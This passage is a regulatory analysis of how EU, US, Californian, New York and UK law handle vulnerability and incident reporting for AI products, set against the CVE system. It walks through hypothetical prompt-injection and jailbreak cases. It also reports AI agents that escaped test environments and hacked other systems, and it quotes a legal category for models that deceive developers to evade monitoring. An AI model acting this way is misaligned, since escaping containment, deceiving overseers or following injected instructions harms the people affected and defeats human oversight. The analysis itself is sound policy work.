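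If a developer offers a chatbot as both a phone app and a website, the CRA covers a prompt injection flaw on the shared server because of the app. If the developer withdrew the app, the CRA would normally no longer cover the flaw. OpenAI generally reserves no CVE IDs for server-side issues, so it could have to report a flaw to the EU without reserving a CVE ID for it.

Many smaller companies rent a model from a large developer instead of running their own. Under the guidance, a third party's generic storage service is not part of the manufacturer's product, because the manufacturer did not develop it, but the manufacturer must still assess it as a dependency. A rented model seems to fall under the same rule. If the model follows instructions in a malicious email, the company that sells the app would have to report the flaw in its app, but the model's developer would not have to report anything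 on that ground.

| AI product | Does the CRA cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent on a laptop, such as Claude Code or Kiro IDE | Yes | Customers install and run it |
| Servers that the agent's maker built for it | Yes | Remote data processing |
| Agent that people use only in a browser, such as Kiro Web | Normally not | Hosted service |
| Model rented from another company | Not as part of the app | The app's maker did not develop it |
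| Free open-source framework, such as PyTorch | Lighter duties at most | Nobody charges for it |
| AI in a car or a medical device | No | Other EU laws apply |
| Weight file offered for download on its own | Unclear | The definition of software refers to "computer code" |

The last row reflects a gap in the drafting. Weights are numbers, and a company that publishes nothing else could argue that it has not supplied software. The question does not arise once somebody builds the weights into an app, because the duties then cover the whole product. NVIDIA's argument about whether a vulnerability belongs to the model or to the software around it matters little here, because the app's maker has to deal with the flaw in either case.

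Open-source software is within the CRA only if someone supplies it commercially. A company can do this by charging for the software, using it to sell other services, or requiring personal data for purposes other than security, compatibility or interoperability. Software counts as open source only if its source code is public and its licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. Many "open" models would fail this test because their developers publish weights but no source code, or forbid certain uses.

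Foundations and companies that sustain a free project for commercial use can be "open-source software stewards". They need a security policy and must cooperate with the authorities, but cannot be fined. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), another law firm's account of the guidance, adds that a company with both a free and a paid version of its software has a steward's duties for the free version. Volunteers who only contribute code have no duties.

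### A broader definition than CVE's

The CRA defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" in a product that a cyber threat can exploit. The EU's 2019 Cybersecurity Act defines a cyber threat as anything that could harm network and information systems, their users or "other persons". The CRA's definition of a vulnerability is broader than CVE's because it does not require a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, and because the CRA has no exception for ways around an imperfect safeguard. Read literally, the definition could cover a jailbreak that helps someone write malware, since the malware would harm other people.

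The duties depend on two narrower terms. An *exploitable* vulnerability, the term that determines what a company may sell, is one that an adversary could use effectively under practical operating conditions. Companies must report an *actively exploited* vulnerability, which is one for which there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system "without permission of the system owner".

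From 11 December 2027, products that companies put on the EU market must be "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". Every developer knows that prompt injection works on language models to some degree. The rule is unlikely to cover this general weakness, since it applies "where applicable" and on the basis of the manufacturer's risk assessment, and the Commission accepts that no product is free of risk. A stricter reading would bar all email assistants built on language models from the EU market.

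According to Orrick, however, the guidance doesn't let manufacturers use cost, commercial strategy or their own tolerance for risk to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If the available measures cannot deal with a risk, the manufacturer may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose. For an AI assistant that reads email from strangers, that could mean removing its ability to send files without approval. EU law could thus require a safeguard that CVE's rules leave to the manufacturer.

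The CRA also requires products to be secure by default. This is stricter than CVE's guidance, which can excuse an insecure default if it is well documented. The CRA's exception is for products tailor-made for a business customer who has agreed to different terms. A coding agent sold to the public with approvals switched off by default would therefore be hard to defend, even with a prominent warning.

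### Repairing and publishing flaws

The CRA's rules for handling vulnerabilities also start in December 2027. A manufacturer must keep a list of its product's software components, test the product regularly, repair vulnerabilities without delay, and have a policy on coordinated disclosure with an address for reports. These duties last for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. AI developers often replace models much sooner, but the CRA lets a manufacturer repair only its latest version if customers can move to it without paying for the new version or for changes to their systems.

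A manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component maintained by someone else must tell the maintainer. If the manufacturer has written a fix, it must also share the code or documentation where appropriate. A company that finds a flaw in an open-source agent library could therefore no longer fix its own copy without telling the library's maintainers.

Once a security update is available, the manufacturer must publish a description of the vulnerability, the affected product, the impact, the severity and advice on what to do. A good CVE Record contains most of this information, but the rule does not require a CVE identifier, so a web page would satisfy it. In justified cases, the manufacturer may delay publication until users have had the chance to install the update.

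It is less certain how this applies to servers. Norvane, the invented company in the earlier example, might repair its assistant's servers overnight and argue that it never made an update "available" to anyone. A regulator could answer that the servers are part of the product and that customers need to know they were exposed. If the regulator is right, a company could still choose not to assign CVE identifiers to server-side flaws, but it would have to publicly describe the ones it repaired.

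### The duty to report active exploitation

Article 14 of the CRA began to apply more than a year before the main rules. It requires up to three reports for each actively exploited vulnerability and each "severe incident", such as an attacker inserting malicious code into the channel that delivers a product's updates.

| Report | Deadline | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware | The event, and the EU countries where the product is available |
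| Full notification | 72 hours after it becomes aware | The product, the general nature of the problem, and measures taken or open to users |
| Final report on a vulnerability | 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure is available | Severity, impact, the repair and anything known about the attacker |
| Final report on a severe incident | One month after the full notification | Severity, impact, the likely cause and continuing measures |

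The manufacturer sends these reports simultaneously to ENISA and a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT). This is normally the CSIRT in the country where the manufacturer makes most of its decisions about product security. If that country is outside the EU, the reports go to the CSIRT in the country where the manufacturer has most of its EU staff. The CSIRT passes each report to its counterparts wherever the product is available, but can delay this on security grounds, for instance while a coordinated disclosure is under way. In rare cases, ENISA receives only an outline at first.

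The manufacturer must also tell affected users, and sometimes all users, about the problem and what they can do about it. There is no fixed deadline for this, but if the manufacturer is too slow, the CSIRT may tell the users itself.

According to SCHUTZWERK, the reporting period starts when a first assessment shows, "with a reasonable degree of certainty", that someone has exploited the flaw in the manufacturer's own product. A CVE ID does not start it, though a published CVE Record for one of the product's components is a reason to investigate. The German cybersecurity agency BSI added in September that a published exploit is not enough either, unless somebody has seen it used. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* warns that a customer complaint or a news story can also start the reporting period. This is compatible with SCHUTZWERK's account if the company investigates at once,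 but a company that leaves a credible complaint unread over a weekend would have trouble claiming that it was unaware.

Whether the provider of an AI product has to report an attack can depend on its logs. An attack on PyTorch might leave a malicious file behind, but a prompt injection may leave only a conversation, which some providers promise business customers they will not keep. Without the conversation, a provider may never have reliable evidence of exploitation and so may never have to report it. From December 2027, the CRA will require products to record relevant activity, but users will be able to opt out.

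Good-faith research does not trigger the duty. If Ines, the researcher in the earlier example, makes an assistant leak the contents of her own test mailbox and tells the assistant's maker, nobody has to notify the authorities. The preamble to the CRA encourages EU countries to adopt guidelines against prosecuting such researchers.

The duty also covers products that a company sold before the CRA's main rules begin, and it continues after support ends. But a company does not have to report exploitation that it knew about before 11 September 2026.

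### The reporting platform so far

Manufacturers file through the Single Reporting Platform, which ENISA built and runs. It opened on time, and three days later Markovic (2026) described it as live in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*. Companies had little chance to practise using it. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide to the law, ENISA published the list of national CSIRTs on 4 September and the platform's address on 10 September, the day before the duty began.

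The first version of the platform has no programming interface, so someone has to fill in a form before the deadline. ComplexDiscovery reported just before the launch that ENISA's advice for an outage was to wait, and that the platform's 72-hour counter could mark a report as late before 72 hours had passed. A company should be able to avoid that fault by keeping its own record of when it became aware and relying on that instead.

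The platform also did not accept voluntary reports at launch. The CRA lets anybody report a vulnerability or a near miss to a CSIRT or ENISA, but a finder like Ines must contact one of them directly to do so. If Ines reports that criminals are already using the flaw, the CSIRT has to tell the manufacturer without undue delay.

ENISA does not appear to have published how many notifications it has received or how many concern AI products. The CRA requires ENISA to report on trends every two years, with the first report due by September 2028. The Commission must assess the platform by the same date. Until then, outsiders have little way to tell whether AI companies comply.

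Fines for breaking the reporting rules can reach €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. ComplexDiscovery points out that the article on fines is not among those that take effect early, which would mean authorities cannot impose fines until 11 December 2027. Even after that date, small companies will not be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline.

Stewards of open-source projects may not have to report yet. The article that extends the duty to them also seems to apply only from December 2027, and according to ENISA's page on the *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*, they will use the platform "once applicable". If so, a foundation that learned today of attacks on a widely used AI framework would have no duty under the CRA to tell anyone.

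### NIS2 and the European database

The NIS2 Directive requires each EU country to name a computer security incident response team (CSIRT) that helps finders and manufacturers coordinate disclosure. Countries must also let finders report anonymously. The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) uses the same CSIRTs. NIS2 also requires ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to run the European Vulnerability Database (EUVD), which describes each vulnerability and lists the affected products or services, the severity and any available patch.

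NIS2 covers vulnerabilities in services as well as products, so ENISA can list a flaw in a browser-only chatbot even though such a flaw is normally outside the CRA. Registration is voluntary and open only for vulnerabilities that are already public. The directive's preamble mentions CVE by name and encourages ENISA to work closely with CVE's operators, which helps to explain why the EUVD relies heavily on CVE IDs.

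The CRA creates one route from a compulsory report to a public entry in the EUVD. ENISA must add a notified vulnerability after a fix or another corrective measure is available, if the vulnerability is publicly known and the manufacturer agrees. Manufacturers can apparently refuse, so the database will not list everything they have reported. A buyer who finds no EUVD number for an assistant therefore cannot conclude that nobody has attacked it.

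An identifier can still be useful as evidence of what a manufacturer knew. According to the CRA's preamble, manufacturers should use the EUVD to detect known exploitable vulnerabilities before they sell a product, so a company that ships a component with a listed flaw would find it hard to claim it did not know about the flaw. But the company's duty depends on the flaw, whether or not it has an identifier, and a notification without a CVE ID is valid.

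NIS2 separately requires medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as health, energy and cloud computing to report significant incidents in their own operations. They must report an incident within 24 hours, give details within 72 hours, and send a final report a month after that. The duty covers hosted AI services that the CRA leaves out, but only when their providers count as cloud companies. An unexploited vulnerability does not trigger the duty.

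### What the AI Act requires

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to change their use, outputs or performance. These systems include AI that companies use to select job applicants or assess credit, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as lifts. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, adversarial inputs and attacks on confidentiality.

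Article 15 calls these "AI specific vulnerabilities", though a CNA might refuse to assign an ID to some of them, such as an altered photograph that only fools a classifier. The article does not require anyone to report such an attack or assign it an ID.

Regulators treat a high-risk AI system that is also a product under the CRA as meeting the cybersecurity rules in Article 15 of the AI Act if it meets the CRA's security requirements and its declaration of conformity shows the level of protection that Article 15 demands. The system must still meet the separate rules on accuracy and robustness. Orrick reports that the Commission may publish guidance on how the two laws fit together.

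Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. An incident can qualify without an attacker. For example, a hiring model that unlawfully marks down older applicants could qualify, although this flaw would never get a CVE ID.

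These duties have not started. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Article 73 is in a different chapter from most of the postponed rules, but it applies only to high-risk systems, so it should have no practical effect before those dates.

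Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have duties under Article 55 of the AI Act. The article covers models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers must test these models against attacks, protect the models and the machines they run on, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

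Article 55 does not set a reporting deadline in days. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, specifies the number of days.

| What happened | First report under the Code | Deadline under Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of the weights | 5 days | No separate category |
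| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights rules | 15 days | 15 days |

Under the Code, the developer then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The report should cover the chain of events, the model, the inputs that caused the harm and any bypassed safeguards. Such a report would suit a jailbreak better than a CVE Record does, but it goes to the AI Office, so other developers would not necessarily learn about the jailbreak method.

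The Code also requires developers to decide in advance who is responsible for risk. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), they must assign four roles: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. This matters for reporting because five days is little time to establish that a breach occurred, and someone must have the authority to decide that it did.

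### Agents that left their test environments

According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Such incidents need not involve a vulnerability in either company's products, because the agents were capable of breaking into computers and did so where nobody had intended it.

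CVE is of little use in such a case. A vulnerability in a company's internal test environment gets no CVE ID, because the environment was never a public product. The systems that the agents entered may have had vulnerabilities with IDs, but those records would name the makers of the systems, not the AI company. The CRA is also a poor fit, because it counts a vulnerability as exploited only if a "malicious actor" exploited it, and it is debatable whether an agent that strays from a test is one.

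The AI Act is a more natural basis for an investigation, because Article 55 concerns incidents and the security of the model, whether or not a product was vulnerable. The Act's reach is also disputed. *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, 2026) describes some lawyers' argument that a research exemption puts this kind of testing outside the law. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

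Neither side has an easy case. The companies can argue that they never meant to test anything in the real world. The Commission can answer that the agents' victims were real and that the exemption cannot cover any model that was already on sale. If the companies' reading prevails, developers would have no duty under Article 55 to report some of the most alarming incidents, because these occur before release.

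### A prompt injection, hour by hour

Suppose Norvane, a Belgian company with 80 employees, sells an office assistant called Tallymail that customers install on their computers. Norvane's servers prepare the prompts and send them to a language model that the company rents from a large American developer. One customer is a hospital.

At 09:00 on Monday 8 March 2027, the hospital tells Norvane that four patient letters have gone to an unknown address. By 16:00, Norvane's engineers have found an email with hidden instructions and a log entry showing that Tallymail followed them. Norvane is now reasonably certain that an attacker exploited its product. On 10 March it adds a filter that blocks similar emails. On 23 March it releases a version that asks for approval before sending files to a new address.

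| Time | Who must act | What is due | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 9 March, 09:00 | Hospital | Early warning, if the incident is significant | NIS2 |
| Tuesday 9 March, 16:00 | Norvane | Early warning to the Belgian CSIRT and ENISA | CRA |
| Thursday 11 March, 09:00 | Hospital | Report of a personal data breach | General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) |
| Thursday 11 March, 09:00 | Hospital | Details of the incident, if significant | NIS2 |
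| Thursday 11 March, 16:00 | Norvane | Full notification | CRA |
| Wednesday 24 March | Norvane | Final report | CRA |
| Sunday 11 April | Hospital | Final report, if significant | NIS2 |

The two organisations' reporting deadlines start at different times because the hospital knew on Monday morning that letters had leaked, while Norvane needed the afternoon to establish that its product was the cause. Norvane must also inform affected users, but the CRA sets no specific deadline for this. Informing them on Monday evening would be sensible, since other customers could then turn off automatic sending straight away.

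The final report is due on 24 March because the 14 days run from the first corrective or mitigating measure. The filter of 10 March probably counts as a mitigating measure, even though a reworded attack might get past it. If the new version had taken until April, Norvane would have had to file its final report before the vulnerability was actually repaired.

Norvane may need to report the same event again under NIS2, because a hosted service of its size can count as a cloud provider. That report would go through the Belgian national system, not ENISA's platform. The CRA's preamble reserves the severe incident category for attacks on the manufacturer's own development, production or maintenance, so under that reading Norvane does not need to file a second CRA report for a severe incident.

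Articles 15 and 73 of the AI Act do not apply, because Tallymail is not a high-risk system and the rules for those systems are not yet in force in March 2027. Norvane does not have to request a CVE ID. The CRA does not yet require it to publish the flaw either. That duty begins in December 2027 and will cover a version already on the market only if Norvane substantially modifies it. ENISA can add the flaw to the EUVD only if the flaw becomes public and Norvane agrees.

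The American developer's position is the least clear. If its model has systemic risk, a leak of patient letters might count as a breach of rules that protect fundamental rights, and under the Code the developer would have 15 days to report it after learning that its model was involved. But the developer could reasonably blame the leak on Tallymail's freedom to send files. It may also never hear of the attack, since Norvane has no clear duty to tell it.

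If the attacker rewords the email on 2 April and reaches a customer who has not installed the new version, it is harder to say whether Norvane must report again. The CRA has no rules like CVE's for deciding what counts as a separate vulnerability. Norvane could treat this as the vulnerability it has already reported, since the new version fixes it. If the attack also worked on the new version, it would be safer to assume that a new 24-hour deadline applies.

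### A jailbreak of the same assistant

Now suppose that on the same Monday a Tallymail user gets past the model's safeguards, obtains instructions for making a poison, and posts the method online. Norvane learns of it at 16:00 but has no report due on Tuesday or Thursday. The CRA's preamble describes active exploitation as a security breach that affects users or other people, and producing forbidden text does not breach anyone's security. This holds even though the broad definition of a vulnerability might cover the jailbreak and the user lacked Norvane's permission to use its servers this way. The GDPR does not apply because no personal data leaked, and NIS2 requires no report because there was no disruption or loss.

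This changes if the text leads to harm. Suppose the police tell the American developer on 12 April that somebody followed the instructions and put a neighbour in hospital. If the developer has signed the Code and its model has systemic risk, it should report to the AI Office by 27 April. If the neighbour had died, the deadline would be 22 April. Norvane would still have nothing to report under the CRA, even though the poisoner used its product.

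If the jailbreak instead made Tallymail open another customer's mailbox, the first case would apply, and Norvane would have to send an early warning by 16:00 on Tuesday.

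## Reporting duties in the United States, the United Kingdom and China

A US federal directive comes closer than any EU law to tying a legal duty to a CVE ID. It gives federal agencies as little as three days to fix certain vulnerabilities in the KEV catalog, and CISA lists a vulnerability there only if it has a CVE ID. The directive binds the agencies that use the software, not the companies that make it. American reporting duties for AI developers come mainly from state laws and concern serious incidents. British law also focuses on incidents, while China requires suppliers to report vulnerabilities to the government whether or not anyone has exploited them.

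### How a CVE ID sets a federal deadline

CISA issued Binding Operational Directive (BOD) 26-04 on 10 June 2026. It binds the civilian agencies of the executive branch, but does not cover national security systems. Under CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), four questions determine how quickly an agency must repair a vulnerability:

- Can people outside the agency reach the affected system?
- Is the vulnerability's CVE ID in the KEV catalog?
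- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Does a successful attack give total control of the system, or only partial control?

CISA publishes answers to the last three for every CVE ID, so an agency only has to work out the first. In the worst case, where a public system has a listed flaw that attackers can exploit automatically to gain total control, the agency has three days to fix it. The agency must also check whether attackers got in before the repair, which is called "forensic triage". Other deadlines are as long as 60 days, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. Some low-risk flaws can wait for the system's next major upgrade.

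Before version 1.3.0 of Langflow, an open-source framework for building AI agents, anyone who could reach a Langflow server could run code on it without logging in. CISA listed this flaw on 5 May 2025 and gave agencies until 26 May to fix it, according to GCVE (2025). The CVE Record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025), includes CISA's later ratings, which describe the flaw as actively exploited, automatable and total in impact. Under the new rules, an agency that put the same version on a public server today would have three days to fix the flaw, down from three weeks.

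ExecutiveGov reports that the directive replaced two earlier ones. One of them, BOD 22-01, established the KEV catalog in 2021 and required agencies to report their progress. SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes that CISA did not penalise agencies that missed deadlines under BOD 22-01. Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to adopt the new timelines, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026).

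Wiley calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and points out that CISA's guidance does not address vulnerabilities that have no patch. Wiley also worries that people will mistake the directive for a schedule that every organisation should follow. Contractors must follow it only if their contracts require it, but CISA has told agencies to review those contracts. An AI company that runs an assistant for a federal agency could therefore face the three-day deadline in its next contract.

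### AI products in the KEV catalog

The catalog contains at least seven flaws in AI software, six of which CISA added in 2026. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 total additions between January and 27 November, so these six make up about 2 percent.

Three of the seven are in Langflow. The 2025 flaw was followed by a code injection flaw, CVE-2026-33017, which agencies had to repair by 8 April 2026, according to Help Net Security's *CISA sounds alarm on Langflow RCE, Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026). The third, CVE-2026-9198, followed in August and also let attackers run code without logging in, according to ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities* (2026).

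LiteLLM, a gateway that lets software call many companies' models, accounts for another three. One is an SQL injection flaw that attackers exploited within days of its publication in April (Paganini, 2026, *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM*). Another is a command injection flaw (ThaiCERT, *CISA Adds BerriAI LiteLLM and Check Point Security Gateway Vulnerabilities*). CISA added the third in early September, in a batch of seven flaws that included one in Starlette, a web framework that many AI applications use (eSecurity Planet, 2026, *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure*).

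The most recent flaw is in MONAI Label, an open-source tool for labelling medical images with AI. Constantin (2026), in *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says*, reports that an attacker instructed a group of AI agents to break into servers at several East Asian universities. The agents failed against two targets. On the third, they found that MONAI Label let them write files where they should not, and they were writing them about 11 minutes after they began to map the application. CISA listed the flaw on Monday 23 November and gave agencies until that Thursday, Thanksgiving. Trent (2026), in *Security Check-in Quick Hits*, identifies the flaw as CVE-2026-133968 and lists 0.8.6 as the fixed version.

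Those attacks took place in September, about ten weeks before the listing. Agencies had no KEV deadline in between, so one that ran MONAI Label in October could have complied with the directive and still been open to the attack. Amazon published its findings only on 20 November, possibly because it was waiting for a fix, which would be ordinary coordinated disclosure.

At least six of the seven are familiar software bugs, and none is known to involve a prompt injection. CVE Records generally show the same pattern, but the conditions for a listing also favour ordinary bugs. According to a CISA bulletin (2026), a vulnerability needs a CVE ID, evidence of exploitation and clear mitigation guidance to be listed. A jailbreak that only produces forbidden text usually doesn't get a CVE ID. A prompt injection may have an ID but lack evidence of exploitation, because the only evidence of an attack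 may be a conversation that nobody saved.

Flaws in hosted assistants are the most important gap. OpenAI generally reserves no CVE IDs for server-side issues, and CISA cannot list a flaw without one, even if attackers have used the flaw to read an agency's files. The agency would have nothing to patch, but the check for an earlier break-in could still be valuable. CISA can list flaws in hosted services. On the day it added a flaw in MONAI Label, it also added one in the mail filter N-able MailAssure, after N-able had fixed its hosted service.

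To meet a three-day deadline, an agency also has to know that it runs the vulnerable software, and scanners can miss the flaw. Expel checked whether three leading scanners could detect the AI flaws with the most evidence of exploitation. All three covered the six Langflow flaws, but average coverage was 44 percent for the top three flaws in Anthropic's Claude products and 22 percent for the top three in Hugging Face's.

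### Disclosure programmes for agencies and their suppliers

Federal civilian agencies must also accept vulnerability reports from outsiders. BOD 20-01, issued in September 2020, requires each agency to publish a vulnerability disclosure policy that covers all its internet-facing systems. The policy must explain what finders may test and how to report, and commit the agency not to recommend legal action against those who follow it in good faith. The 2026 directive did not revoke BOD 20-01.

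The agency must tell CISA immediately if someone reports a new flaw in commercial software or services that could affect others. For example, if a researcher makes an agency's public chatbot reveal another person's benefit claim, and the fault lies in a product that many agencies buy, the agency must pass the report on even if the flaw has no CVE ID. It is less clear whether a jailbreak qualifies, because the directive covers security vulnerabilities and does not mention AI.

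No equivalent rule covers contractors in general. In March 2025, the House of Representatives passed the Federal Contractor Cybersecurity Vulnerability Reduction Act, which would add disclosure policies to federal contracting rules, but the bill does not appear to have become law. An AI supplier to the government may therefore have no public channel for flaw reports unless its contract requires one.

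### California's safety incidents

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. It covers companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines four kinds of incident:

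- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results.
- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

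A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control.

These thresholds exclude almost everything that gets a CVE ID. They would not cover the leak of four patient letters through Tallymail, the invented assistant in the previous section, or the jailbreak that put one neighbour in hospital. The EU's Code of Practice would call for a report of the jailbreak. Theft of a model's weights is reportable in California only if somebody is injured, while the EU's Code calls for a report either way.

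SB 53 is also poorly suited to covering the agents that left their test environments and hacked other systems. If nobody was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion, only the fourth category could apply, and it requires deception. An agent can break out of a test without deceiving anyone, for instance if its developer left a network connection open by mistake.

A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The state's reporting form has to cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The form need not include a field for a CVE ID or for the flaw that caused the incident.

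Members of the public can also file reports, so a finder can report an incident even if the developer stays silent. Developers' reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish an annual summary of anonymised, aggregated data, so readers will probably not be able to connect an incident to a CVE Record. Developers with revenue above $500 million face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

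### New York's 72 hours

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and the final one on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Polk's *New York Joins California*. The amendments brought the act closer to California's law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. The incident report contents that IRMI lists match California's four items, which do not include an identifier.

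New York's reporting rule differs from California's mainly in the deadline and what starts it. Developers have 72 hours instead of 15 days, and they must report whenever they "reasonably believe" an incident has occurred, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. Suppose a developer finds strong evidence on 5 January 2027 that a model has deceived its monitoring system, and confirms it on 20 January. New York would expect a report by 8 January. In California, the developer could argue that it discovered the incident only on 20 January and had until 4 February. A company subject to both laws will probably send both reports by the earlier date.

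New York will also have a dedicated office in its Department of Financial Services. The office can write rules and will charge developers fees to pay for its work. It could add a field for related CVE IDs to its form without new legislation. The attorney general enforces the law, and people harmed by a violation cannot sue under it.

According to *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, Illinois and Connecticut have passed similar laws with the same threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. Bills in other states set different thresholds, such as at least 25 deaths in a New Jersey bill and more than 100 deaths or serious injuries in a Michigan bill.

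### Could federal law override the states?

Congress does not appear to have passed a law that overrides these state rules. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* describes a White House executive order that tries to limit them through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so developers still have to comply unless a court blocks the law or Congress overrides it.

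Under SB 53, California can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least as strict as those in SB 53. A developer can then comply with SB 53 by following that document, even if it doesn't require any report to California. A developer that chooses this option and then breaks the federal standard also violates SB 53, so even voluntary federal guidance could become binding.

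A 2022 federal law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, will require operators in sectors such as energy and health to report major cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours. The requirement depends on a final rule that CISA has repeatedly delayed and that does not appear to be in effect. The law covers incidents regardless of the software involved, but an unexploited flaw in an AI product would not trigger the reporting duty.

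### Attempts to adapt CVE to AI

In May 2024, Senators Mark Warner and Thom Tillis introduced the Secure Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have required NIST to update the NVD for AI vulnerabilities and CISA to update the CVE Program or develop a new process for them. The bill also proposed a public database of AI security and safety incidents. Reporting by companies would have been voluntary.

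The bill expired with that Congress in January 2025. A House bill from September 2024, the AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, would also have had NIST add AI vulnerabilities to the NVD. It got through committee but also expired then, and no successor to either bill appears to have become law. The CVE Program decided without legislation that its rules already cover AI, which achieved part of what the senators wanted.

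Besides the information-sharing centre described earlier, the AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that federal agencies share the AI vulnerabilities they know about with the private sector, and that they "take advantage of existing cyber vulnerability sharing mechanisms". CVE is the obvious mechanism to use. These recommendations are addressed to the government and do not require AI companies to report anything.

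Palo Alto Networks supports this approach but argues that CVE would first have to widen its scope, because it has historically excluded harmful artefacts such as backdoored models and poisoned datasets. This argument is fair for datasets, which are hard to describe as products with vulnerable versions, but too pessimistic about backdoors, since current rules allow a CNA to assign an ID when someone has tampered with a legitimate product.

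A presidential task force discussed incident reporting at a meeting on 12 November 2026, according to Campus Technology's *U.S. AI Task Force Discusses Vendor Incident Reporting* (2026). Emil Michael, the Defense Department's technology lead, described progress toward national reporting standards for AI developers. The task force also considered how to encourage critical infrastructure operators to disclose vulnerabilities and attacks without fear of legal consequences. It announced no rule on who must report, what triggers a report or how quickly it is due.

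For now, developers decide what to publish about misbehaving models. OpenAI adopted a framework for these decisions on 16 September. It covers unauthorised actions and failures that contradict the company's published safety claims, in training as well as in use, even when they cause no actual harm. The framework is far broader than SB 53, but OpenAI can change or abandon it at any time.

### The United Kingdom's voluntary code

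Britain's main document on AI security is the voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, which the government published in January 2025. Its 13 principles cover a system's life from design to disposal. Developers and the organisations that operate AI systems are supposed to publish a clear vulnerability disclosure policy and maintain a plan for incidents. The code uses "shall" for these requirements, but they are not legally binding.

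ETSI, a European standards body, turned the code into a technical specification in April 2025 and later into a European standard, EN 304 223. Customers can make the standard binding on a supplier by requiring compliance in their contracts. For example, if a hospital trust did this when buying an AI assistant, the supplier would need a working disclosure policy to meet the contract.

Neither the code nor the standard requires a CVE ID. The closest British reference is in the *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, which the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published with CISA and other agencies in 2023. These suggest that developers respond to reports with bulletins that include "common vulnerability enumeration". The phrase mixes the names of CVE and CWE, so it could mean either.

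Britain's binding rules come from the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022, which was not written for AI. Since April 2024, it has required makers of consumer devices such as smart speakers to publish a contact for vulnerability reports and say when finders can expect a reply. The rules cover a speaker with a built-in assistant but not a chatbot used in a browser. Manufacturers do not have to pass the reports to the government.

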